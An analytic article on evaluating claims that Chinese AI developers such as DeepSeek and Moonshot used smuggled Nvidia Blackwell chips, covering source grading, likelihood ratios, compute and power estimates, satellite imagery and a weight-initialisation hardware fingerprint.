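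Customs officers did make both seizures. PC Gamer's *'Pregnant' smuggler caught after 200 CPUs are found in her prosthetic belly* describes a woman stopped at the crossing between Zhuhai and Macao with nine iPhones and 202 Intel Alder Lake processors, which go into ordinary personal computers. Wccftech's *70 NVIDIA Quadro GPUs Attempted To Be Smuggled Among Live Lobsters* reports that the lobsters were in a van with 70 Nvidia Quadro K2200 graphics cards, a model from 2014. Customs valued the cards and the lobsters together at $76,500. PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* reports that the suspects faced up to seven years in prison.

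None of this hardware was a restricted accelerator, so Anthropic was wrong to present the cases as ways around US export controls. Nvidia was right that a full AI server would not fit under a dress, but it attacked the weakest examples in Anthropic's post. The same paragraph also mentioned Chinese shell companies and documented smuggling cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which Nvidia's "tall tales" reply did not address.

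*How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate* (Combs, 2025) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft had spent months lobbying the Trump administration to overhaul the chip rules. Jensen Huang warned that the Diffusion Rule would force the American chip industry to retreat from the rest of the world as it already had from China. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the rule would have constrained, and wanted the rule to be stricter. It asked the government to lower the amount a middle-tier country could buy without a licence, then equivalent to 1,700 H100s. Nvidia accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators" to win the AI race. Nolan also quotes Anthropic's reply that national security is bigger than any one company's interest.

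Knowing these interests helps a reader guess which way each company is likely to exaggerate, but it doesn't show whether a particular claim is true. In this case, the customs reports were far more useful.

### Did DeepSeek use Blackwells?

On 10 December 2025, the technology news site The Information reported in *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (2025) that DeepSeek was developing its next major model with several thousand Blackwell chips. It cited six unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. They said that smugglers had sent the chips to data centres in countries that were allowed to buy them, then taken the servers apart and brought the pieces into China.

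Other outlets described the alleged scheme in more detail. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, shell companies in Southeast Asia bought and installed the servers, and contractors for Nvidia's partners inspected them before the smugglers dismantled everything. The smugglers reportedly preferred servers with eight chips, which are easier to move than Nvidia's largest systems. At eight chips each, several thousand chips would still fill several hundred servers.

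Nvidia replied that it had seen nothing to substantiate reports of such "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them. It described them as sites built to deceive Nvidia and its partners, then taken apart, smuggled and rebuilt elsewhere. It said such smuggling "seems far-fetched" but that it pursues every tip.

Nvidia did not mention DeepSeek or Blackwell in its statement, which would be true even if DeepSeek had thousands of Blackwells and nobody had told Nvidia. It would also be true if the servers came from a real data centre that had operated for months and then sold its equipment, because nobody would have built that data centre to deceive anyone. Six months earlier, Nvidia had answered the H100 allegations by saying that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s, but it gave no similar assurance about Blackwells in this reply. Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were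 moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, so "far-fetched" seems too strong, though his acknowledgement doesn't establish that anyone used phantom data centres.

A US government source first appeared on 23 February 2026, when Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quoted a senior Trump administration official, again unnamed, who said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells. The official said the chips were "likely" in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, but gave no number and would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

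ICD 203 treats these remarks differently. The official stated as fact that Blackwells were used, but qualified the claim about where they were. Their location matters more legally, since renting Blackwells abroad might not have broken any rule at the time.

The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from the model before releasing it. This makes the allegation hard to disprove, because a model without such signs could come from an honest developer or from one that had removed them. Researchers later looked for a hardware fingerprint in the published weights of DeepSeek V4, presumably the model the official meant. Reuters also wrote that the model could come out as soon as the following week, which was easy to check. DeepSeek did not release a preview of V4 until April, though it may just have been late.

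Nvidia had answered The Information's report but declined to comment this time. DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised "expansive use of export controls" and the politicisation of technology, but did not deny that DeepSeek had the chips.

The following grades are reasonable for a reader with only public information:

| Statement | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Information: DeepSeek is using several thousand Blackwells | B3 | The outlet has a good record on technology companies. The claim fits earlier reports that DeepSeek obtained H100s, but outsiders cannot tell whether the six people learned of it separately. |
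| Nvidia: it has had no tips about phantom data centres | B2 | Nvidia knows what tips it has received and would take a risk by lying. Nothing public contradicts it. |
| US official: DeepSeek trained a model on Blackwells | F3 | Readers cannot check the official's record. The claim agrees with The Information's but may share its origin. |
| US official: the chips are in Inner Mongolia | F6 | Reuters presented the location as new, so there is little to compare it with. |

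Nvidia's "far-fetched" comment gets no grade because it is an opinion. Senior officials can read secret intelligence, but that doesn't show they describe it accurately, and nobody outside the government knows what this official had read. Another analyst might still give the official a B because of that access.

### How much one report should change an estimate

Letter and number grades cannot be added together, so they don't show how far two or three reports should shift an opinion. A likelihood ratio can show this by measuring how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

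The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer trained a model on Blackwells. The analyst also thinks there is a 60% chance that a news outlet would publish a story like The Information's if the claim were true, and a 20% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3.

To use it, the analyst turns the starting probability into odds, multiplies by the ratio and turns the result back into a probability:

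Starting odds: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43

Odds after one report: 0.43 × 3 = 1.29

New probability: 1.29 / (1 + 1.29) = 56%

If two more reports arrive with the same ratio and all three are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by 3 for each new report. After all three, the odds are 0.43 × 27 = 11.6, a probability of 92%. If all three reports come from one origin, the second and third add nothing and the probability stays at 56%.

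| Starting probability | After one report, or three from one origin | After three independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 75% |
| 30% | 56% | 92% |
| 50% | 75% | 96% |

Whether the reports are independent matters more here than most disagreements about the starting point. An analyst who counts one report three times could raise the estimate from 56% to 92%, which is a change from "likely" to "very likely" in ICD 203's vocabulary and from "even chance" to "highly likely" in NATO's.

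By the same arithmetic, a denial barely changes the estimate. Suppose a developer would deny the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 98% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 0.97, so a denial lowers a 30% estimate to about 29%. An admission matters much more. If a developer would admit to smuggling 5% of the time when guilty and 0.5% of the time when innocent, perhaps because of a mistranslation, the ratio is 10 and the estimate rises to 81%.

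The Information's six sources shouldn't be treated as six independent reports, because some of them may have worked together or heard the story from the same dealer. Counting them separately, at a likelihood ratio of 3 each, would raise the estimate from 30% to 99.7%, which is far too much certainty to draw from anonymous sources. Still, having six sources makes it less likely that one person invented everything, so the story might deserve a higher ratio than one with a single source.

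A ratio also applies only to the claim the analyst worked it out for. The US official didn't say how many chips DeepSeek used, so the official's statement supports "DeepSeek used Blackwells" much more than "DeepSeek used several thousand Blackwells".

### Detecting circular reporting

Circular reporting happens when one piece of information comes back by another route and looks like confirmation. NATO warns specialised intelligence units not to mix other units' findings into their reports, because the analysts who combine the reports would then receive those findings twice. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a companion directive to ICD 203, tells US analysts to cite the most original source they can use and encourages them to state which sources meaningfully corroborate one another.

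A reader can assess news stories in much the same way, by tracing each attribution back to its original source. The December allegation soon appeared in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* and The Asia Business Daily's *Brought in Through Indirect Channels as Individual Components*. All of them credit The Information, as does Tom's Hardware, so five stories amount to one report. Alleyne properly calls the report "unverified" but does not name the outlet that published it, so a later reader could easily mistake that version for a separate investigation.

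A new detail in a news report suggests independence only if the outlet obtained it from its own source. Bloomberg wrote that the data centres were in unspecified countries, while The Decoder placed them in Southeast Asia and The Asia Business Daily added that DeepSeek had been buying chips indirectly for two years. Both additions came from The Information's article, most of which is behind a paywall, so they can look like further reporting.

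Footnotes make it easier to trace a claim to its source. Anthropic's submission states that leading Chinese laboratories had been forced to "stockpile and smuggle" American chips, citing only *DeepSeek Debates*, the SemiAnalysis article by Patel and colleagues. The two documents therefore count as one source on smuggling. Anthropic's post about the submission attributed the progress of laboratories like DeepSeek to chips obtained before the controls. Both statements could be true of different chips, but neither adds evidence that DeepSeek smuggled any.

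The February story is harder to grade. An early version in Deccan Herald described the news as "not previously reported" and did not mention The Information. The fuller version credits The Information's earlier story and calls the official's remarks "U.S. government confirmation". Reuters had its own source, unlike the December relays. But "confirmation" implies that the government found out independently, and the official refused to say how the government knew.

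The government may have had its own intelligence, perhaps from before December. It may have started with The Information's article and found little more. Or officials may have been among the six people who spoke to The Information, in which case the same knowledge reached the public twice. The Inner Mongolia location is some evidence that the government had additional information, though readers couldn't tell it from a wrong guess.

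An analyst can allow for this by giving the second report a smaller ratio. In the invented example, a fully independent statement with a ratio of 3 would raise the estimate from 56% to 79%, while a pure echo would leave it at 56%. A statement that might be either independent or an echo could be given a ratio of 1.5, which would raise the estimate to 66%. A government document that described the Blackwells and dated from before 10 December 2025 would show that officials had not learned of them from the article, though those officials could still have been The Information's sources.

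## Testing the number against computing, money and electricity

A reader can test the reported size of a stockpile even when every report of it comes from one anonymous source. A developer must have had access to at least enough chips to train the models it has published. It cannot own more chips than it could pay for, or run more than it could power.

### From a published model to a number of chips

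A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameter. Many recent models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, so the calculation counts only those, called the active parameters.

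operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Dividing by what one chip can do during the run gives the number of chips:

chips = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × run time in seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into these operations. Chips lose the rest mostly while waiting for data or for one another. Cunningham says the formula leaves out some of the work, such as routing tokens through the network, and considers it accurate only to an order of magnitude.

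DeepSeek-V3 makes a good test because DeepSeek disclosed everything except the utilisation. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The main training stage took 2.664 million H800-hours, or about 54 days (4.7 million seconds) on 2,048 chips. An H800 calculates as fast as H100. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the H100's peak at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and with 16-bit numbers it is half that. At 35% of the 16-bit peak, the formula gives:

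3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 4.7 million) ≈ 2,000 chips

This is very close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The disclosed figures are consistent with each other and require no extraordinary performance from the chips. If they had implied a speed above the H800's peak, at least one of them would have to be false. The match doesn't prove that DeepSeek used those chips, because the run time comes from the same document as the chip count.

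Analysts can easily use the wrong peak. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, but its utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak was only about 17%. An analyst who assumed 35% would have predicted about 1,000 chips, half the disclosed number.

Including the later training stages, V3's 2.788 million H800-hours come to about 57 days on 2,048 chips. At equal efficiency, 50,000 such chips would do the same work in just over two days, though efficiency would probably fall because the chips have to keep exchanging results. A company with either number of chips could have published V3's figures, so they have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and neither confirm nor refute a large stock.

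### How many Blackwells a training run needs

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026, applies the same formula to five Chinese models whose published weights match Blackwell hardware. It assumes 35% utilisation and a run of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Model | Developer | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Range |
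|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |

As a check, Unemployment Labs did the same calculation for DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the disclosed 2,048. But for the five newer models, the top of each range is 8 to 18 times the bottom. The estimates also assume that each developer trained its model on the same kind of chip that created the model's starting values. If a developer created those values on a few Blackwells and then trained on other chips, the table's estimate is for a cluster that never existed.

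Anyone can redo the estimate for V4-Pro, because *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives its 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. Training on that scale takes 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times V3's total. During V3's main training stage, each H800 averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, rate a B200 or B300 at about 2.5 H100s, so either Blackwell chip would average about 860 trillion if used as efficiently as the H800s. V4-Pro would then need about 131,000 chip-days, or 2,200 chips for 60 days, which agrees with Unemployment Labs' estimate.

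The table below varies the assumed speed. In the top row, DeepSeek is assumed to use its Blackwells half as efficiently as its H800s, which is possible with unfamiliar hardware. The bottom row uses a record speed that Nvidia reports for training DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s, which few developers would sustain for months.

| Average speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | Chips for a 60-day run | Chips for a 90-day run |
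|---|---|---|
| 430 | 4,400 | 2,900 |
| 860 | 2,200 | 1,500 |
| 1,648 | 1,100 | 760 |

Doubling either the speed or the run time halves the number of chips needed. A developer willing to wait a year could train V4-Pro on about 360 Blackwells, so the lower limit depends partly on how long the developer will wait. Competition makes a year-long run unlikely.

A disclosed Blackwell run suggests that these cluster sizes are ordinary. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train a South Korean model with 33 billion active parameters on 512 B200s for about 70 days. That is about 36,000 chip-days, a little over a quarter of the V4-Pro estimate.

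Kimi K3 is harder to estimate because Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used. Cunningham used another Chinese model's figure of 35 trillion and calculated that 50,000 GB300s could theoretically finish K3's main run in about five days. The same run would take about 2,800 chips 90 days, or 4,200 chips 60 days. Those chip counts are mostly above Unemployment Labs' best estimate but well within its range.

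LongCat-2.0, the model that Cunningham borrowed from, shows that a chip count means little without the chip type. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, disclosed that it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. The training took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly the same as V4-Pro. But Meituan wrote that its chips had less memory than an H800, which suggests an older Huawei chip or something similar. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of those would have taken about 33 days, so Meituan would have used roughly 13 times as many chip-days as V4-Pro would need on Blackwells.

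### What the training run leaves out

The formula covers one successful run and leaves out earlier experiments and any failed attempts. DeepSeek reported no irrecoverable failures while training V3, but other developers may have had to restart. Cunningham thinks the final run may be a fifth or less of all the computing that goes into a model.

For V4-Pro, five times the final run would be about 655,000 Blackwell chip-days, which the same 2,200 chips could complete in 300 days. The developer would need more chips only if it did the additional work faster than that or ran experiments during the final training. Multiplying the size of the training cluster by five assumes that all the work happens at once.

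Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training reinforces the ones that score well, also takes computing. DeepSeek reported that all of V3's training after the main run and the extension to longer texts took 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the total. V4's procedure is far more elaborate. DeepSeek trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, used reinforcement learning on each, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

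Patel and colleagues noted that DeepSeek's paper on R1, its first major reasoning model, omits the amount of computing used in training. They concluded that DeepSeek left the figure out because it would have revealed more chips than the company wanted to admit to having. That may be right, but many developers leave out such details.

Serving users may need more chips than training does. From DeepSeek's estimated revenue and its published prices, Cunningham infers that its paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test under conditions that favoured Nvidia, a rack of 72 GB300 chips processed about 79 billion tokens a day. At that rate, DeepSeek would need 2,700 to 9,100 Blackwell chips to serve its paying customers, not counting its free chatbot.

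A heavy serving load is still poor evidence of restricted chips, because DeepSeek can serve its users on Chinese hardware. Cunningham calculates that the 16,000 Huawei chips in the leaked investor minutes could plausibly handle the current load. The number of users is even weaker evidence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an official count of 602 million people in China who had used generative AI by December 2025, but finds that casual users, who send a few short queries a day, barely affect demand for computing.

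### What 50,000 chips would cost

An H200 cost about $35,000 on the mainland in late 2025. At that price, 50,000 chips would cost $1.75 billion, though H100s were probably somewhat cheaper. Prices have since tripled, so a similar purchase in late 2026 would cost about $5 billion.

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. The estimate was for a mixed fleet, so it is not a price for 50,000 H100s. It also can't confirm the number of chips, because SemiAnalysis probably calculated the cost from that number. Allen gives the cost as $1.63 billion but credits SemiAnalysis, so his figure is not independent evidence.

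In the same article, Patel and colleagues were "confident" only that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. At $35,000 each, $500 million would buy about 14,000 chips, enough for the 10,000 H100s in their estimate but far short of the 50,000 that Alexandr Wang claimed.

Whether DeepSeek could have paid $1.75 billion by January 2025 depends on how much High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it, could spend. DeepSeek had about 150 employees at the time and first raised money from institutional investors in July 2026. A hedge fund mostly manages its clients' money and can buy servers only with its fees and its owners' profits. Without High-Flyer's accounts, an outsider can conclude that 50,000 H100s would have been a very large purchase for the two companies, but can't rule it out.

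The number of chips a developer could have bought increases as it raises money. Moonshot's funding round in the summer of 2026 reached $3.5 billion. Unemployment Labs prices a Blackwell at roughly $70,000, based on a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 of them, for ByteDance's use in Malaysia, would cost more than $2.5 billion. At that price, Moonshot could have bought about 50,000 Blackwells if it had spent the entire round on them. A cluster of the size Unemployment Labs estimates for K3 would cost $150 million to $200 million, which Moonshot could easily afford.

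A developer that can't afford to buy chips can rent them. DeepSeek valued its H800s at $2 an hour each when it calculated V3's training cost. At that rate, a developer could use 50,000 of them for a month for $73 million. A developer's bank balance therefore limits how many chips it can own much more than how many it can use. Unemployment Labs' prices show what the clusters were worth, but the developers may have paid much less to use them.

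### How much electricity they would use

Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for the other computing equipment in a data centre, bringing the total to a little over 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 50,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts. With Epoch's default allowance for cooling and electrical losses at operators other than the largest cloud companies, the site's peak demand would be about 100 megawatts.

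The power estimate gives a second way to work out the price. Epoch puts the cost of servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt, so 70 megawatts' worth would cost about $1.8 billion, close to the total calculated from the price per server. Land, buildings and utility works would add more than $800 million if the owner had to build from nothing.

China as a whole has more than enough electricity for 50,000 H100s. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the country, and the chips would use about 0.3% of it. Other published estimates of the total differ by a factor of 15, but even a much lower total would leave plenty of room. The chips also don't have to be in one building.

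Power is a useful test only when a claim names a site, and it works best on large claims. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the power use of a standard rack of 72 Blackwell chips at over 100 kilowatts, about ten times that of a rack in an ordinary data centre. The 2,200 Blackwells that could have trained V4-Pro would fill about 31 of these racks and need only a few megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mostly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be inside existing buildings and have no recognisable features.

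### What satellite images can and cannot settle

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because almost all the electricity they use turns into heat. Analysts look for rows of cooling units with fans on top, backup generators beside the building and a substation that connects it to the grid. The capacity of each limits how much computing equipment the site can run.

Epoch estimates the cooling capacity of each unit from its type, size and number of fans. It multiplies this by the number of units and divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment. At a Google data centre in Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two large fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Based on manufacturers' specifications, an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but Epoch expects to be within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases. Mistaking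 one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Generators and substations provide a cross-check. Operators often install enough backup generators to run the whole site, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites. A substation's equipment limits how much power the site can draw from the grid. In China, operators often enclose their substations in a building, leaving little more than the cables visible from above. Permits can provide the missing information in the United States, but public access to them varies by country.

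Cottier and Bye applied this method to Huawei's data-centre campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the north zone had few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye judged them unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left them out. The cooling equipment on four buildings in the other two zones could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

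In satellite images, three of the four buildings seemed to be operating. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured ghost images, which occur when a fan moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a building-by-building timeline, also allows for empty racks by applying a reported occupancy rate of about 76%. Excluding the idle building and the empty racks reduces the estimate from 286 megawatts of capacity to 170 megawatts in operation.

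The estimate so far rests mostly on what is visible from above. To identify the chips, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that each chip goes into service four months after it is sold. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Inferring the chip type this way is reasonable for a Huawei campus, since Huawei has good reason to install its own chips, but the same images would fit other hardware equally well. At a little over 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the 170 megawatts could run about 117,000 H100s, with 44% more computing power than the estimate for the Ascends. The power per chip doesn't distinguish them either, because Cunningham's estimate of 23 megawatts for DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips also works out at about 1.4 kilowatts each.

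According to FAS, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips, or about power consumption. FAS accepts that the images cannot show GPUs but considers them good enough for broad estimates of capacity. The Horinger study supports FAS's view on capacity and Heim and Pilz's view that images reveal little about chip type. Images also cannot show who rents the computers, and Epoch often doesn't know this even for American sites it has studied closely.

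The US official who alleged that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwells said the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia but did not name the site. If someone identified it, satellite images could rule out a large stockpile there by showing too little cooling or too small a grid connection. They could hardly confirm a small one, because almost any large AI data centre would have room for 5,000 Blackwells, whatever chips it contained. That many would fill about 70 racks and use well under 20 megawatts, while the smallest of Horinger's three working buildings uses an estimated 42 megawatts.

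## Reading the hardware from a published model

Satellite images show roughly how much hardware a data centre can run, but not which chips it contains. A model's published weights (its parameters) sometimes contain traces of the chip used. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a method through Unemployment Labs for finding these traces. He reported that those in six recent Chinese models match Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Earlier allegations about Blackwells came without published technical evidence.

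DePue's method relies on the random values a model starts with, which can help identify the hardware if they depend on it. That dependence had come up as a complication in *Load Pytorch weights and see what seed it was trained on*, a forum thread for users of PyTorch, the software that most large developers use to build models. A reply there said that the random seed behind a set of weights could not be found unless the developer had stored it, and that different hardware might generate different random numbers anyway. In 2025, University of Virginia researchers still thought that inferring a model's hardware was very hard.

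### How a chip leaves a pattern

Developers give every weight a random value before training begins, because weights that started out identical would receive identical corrections and stay identical. The values come from a pseudorandom generator, such as PyTorch's Philox, which uses a formula to turn a whole number called the seed into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same series, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

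A chip fills billions of weights quickly by splitting the work among parallel threads. Each thread has its own series of numbers, which depends on the seed and the thread's position. Each thread fills one weight in the first stretch, then all the threads move on together to the next stretch.

Suppose a seed gives four threads these numbers:

| Thread | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
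| A | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.3 |
| C | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| D | −0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A chip with only three threads has no thread D, so A, B and C also have to fill the places that D would have filled. Twelve weights would come out like this:

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
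| Four threads | 0.4 | −0.3 | 1.2 | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Three threads | 0.4 | −0.3 | 1.2 | −1.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | −0.5 |

Nine of the twelve numbers appear in both rows, but only the first three are in the same place. Anyone who knew the seed could tell from the finished row how many threads had filled it.

Real chips use hundreds of thousands of threads. An Nvidia accelerator contains many processor cores, which the company calls streaming multiprocessors. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per core when it fills a large enough block of weights. The number of threads therefore depends on the number of cores:

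| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM (the version for large AI servers), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

With the same seed, a B300 and a GB300 would produce the same first 303,104 weights in a block, but almost none of the later weights would match. In a block of 500 million weights, 0.06% would match. A block of fewer than 270,336 weights can't be used to tell these chips apart, because all of them can fill it in a single pass.

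### Finding the seed and the thread count

Training overwrites most of the starting values, but not all. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* explains that some weights belong to tokens that never appear in the training text. A language model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and developers usually reserve some tokens for later use. If a reserved token never appears in training, its row stays almost exactly as it was. Other weights change a lot but may keep a faint correlation with their starting values.

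Even a faint correlation can be convincing if it extends over enough weights. Between two unrelated sets of *n* numbers, the correlation typically strays from zero by about 1/√*n*. A measured correlation *r* is therefore *r*√*n* standard deviations, or sigma, away from what chance would produce on average. In a thousand weights, a correlation of 0.01 is only 0.3 sigma and means nothing. In 24 million weights, it is overwhelming:

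0.01 × √24,000,000 ≈ 49 sigma

DePue's search generates the starting values that a candidate seed and thread count would have produced and compares them with the published weights. It covered roughly 6 trillion combinations, enough that some wrong combination is bound to score well by chance. A random score exceeds 7.3 sigma about once in 7 trillion tries, which is reasonably close to Unemployment Labs' estimate that the best chance match would reach about 8. The six models' best matches scored far higher, between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and no single test that Unemployment Labs reports scored below 20.

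The researchers also kept some weights out of the search. They then tested the best combination on those weights without adjusting it, as Owen describes. A combination that had scored best only by luck would do no better than chance on them.

DePue then ran the process forwards on real chips for two models. According to the Russian news article *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026), standard PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of these rows matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows from the seed the search had found.

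These runs are better evidence than another high sigma score would be, because the search relies on DePue's own reconstruction of how each chip arranges its numbers, which could contain a mistake. In these runs, the chip and unmodified software arranged the numbers.

The search can easily miss a model, though. PyTorch accepts about 18 billion billion different 64-bit seeds, so 6 trillion combinations cover less than a millionth of them. The method presumably works as often as it does because engineers tend to choose short, simple seeds. If a developer chose a long random seed, the search would probably find nothing, whatever hardware the developer used.

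### Which models matched

All four companies whose models match Blackwell had earlier models that match Hopper.

| Developer | Latest listed Hopper match | Blackwell matches | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 |
| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 152 |
| | | Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
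| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

The six matches are closer to five independent ones, because Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as K3, and Unemployment Labs thinks it may be K3 with further training.

Not every Chinese developer has made this change. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun match Hopper. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which the company says it trained on other accelerators, has no Nvidia fingerprint. This variety is mildly reassuring, since a method biased towards finding Blackwells would probably have found them at more companies.

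A better check comes from 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The method agreed with the disclosure every time, but the sample is small. A method that was wrong 12% of the time would still get all 24 right about once in 20 attempts. Some of the disclosures are also imprecise. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra has the expected 152-core pattern, but its technical report names the GB200 for only one phase of training.

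The score also leaves out models for which the search found no usable pattern, so it measures how often a reading is right but is of little use for estimating how many Blackwell-made models the method would miss.

### The AMD alternative

A very high sigma score rules out luck, but not a different chip that arranges its numbers in the same way. Unemployment Labs found one, the MI300X made by Nvidia's competitor AMD. Owen reports that an MI300X produces the same layouts as a Blackwell if its operator sets it to use 148 or 152 of its 304 processing units. Using 152, exactly half, seems less peculiar than using 148.

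To tell Nvidia chips from AMD chips, the researchers looked at a calculation that the two perform slightly differently. Such small differences are common. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that two models trained on different types of GPU can end up with different weights, even with the same seed and data order.

The researchers found 377 surviving values in V4-Flash for which Nvidia and AMD chips would give different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had altered them slightly. This is very strong evidence against AMD chips having been used for V4-Flash.

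The same test could not answer the question for the other five models. It requires starting values that are almost perfectly preserved, and Kimi K3 may have too few, with 13 surviving rows compared with several hundred in V4-Flash. The GB200 run is also inconclusive, because a suitably configured MI300X could have produced the same layout.

For these five, the argument against AMD chips rests on plausibility. A developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way for no obvious benefit, which Unemployment Labs considers very unlikely. That seems right, particularly for MiniMax-M3 with its 148-core pattern. Using AMD chips would not do much for the developers' reputations, because the United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China. If Moonshot had used them, the claim that it used Blackwells would be false, but it would still have used restricted hardware.

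### Starting values and training

In the post announcing the work, which PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) reproduces, DePue promised "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwells. DePue is more careful in the report, writing that the fingerprint shows which hardware produced the starting values, which is evidence, but not proof, that Blackwells also did the training. Some coverage went further than either the post or the report. Emergent describes the patterns as "consistent only with" Blackwell, although it mentions AMD a few paragraphs later.

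Setting a model's starting weights is a tiny part of the work of training it, and a single chip could do it. Strictly speaking, a match shows only that somebody used at least one chip of that type.

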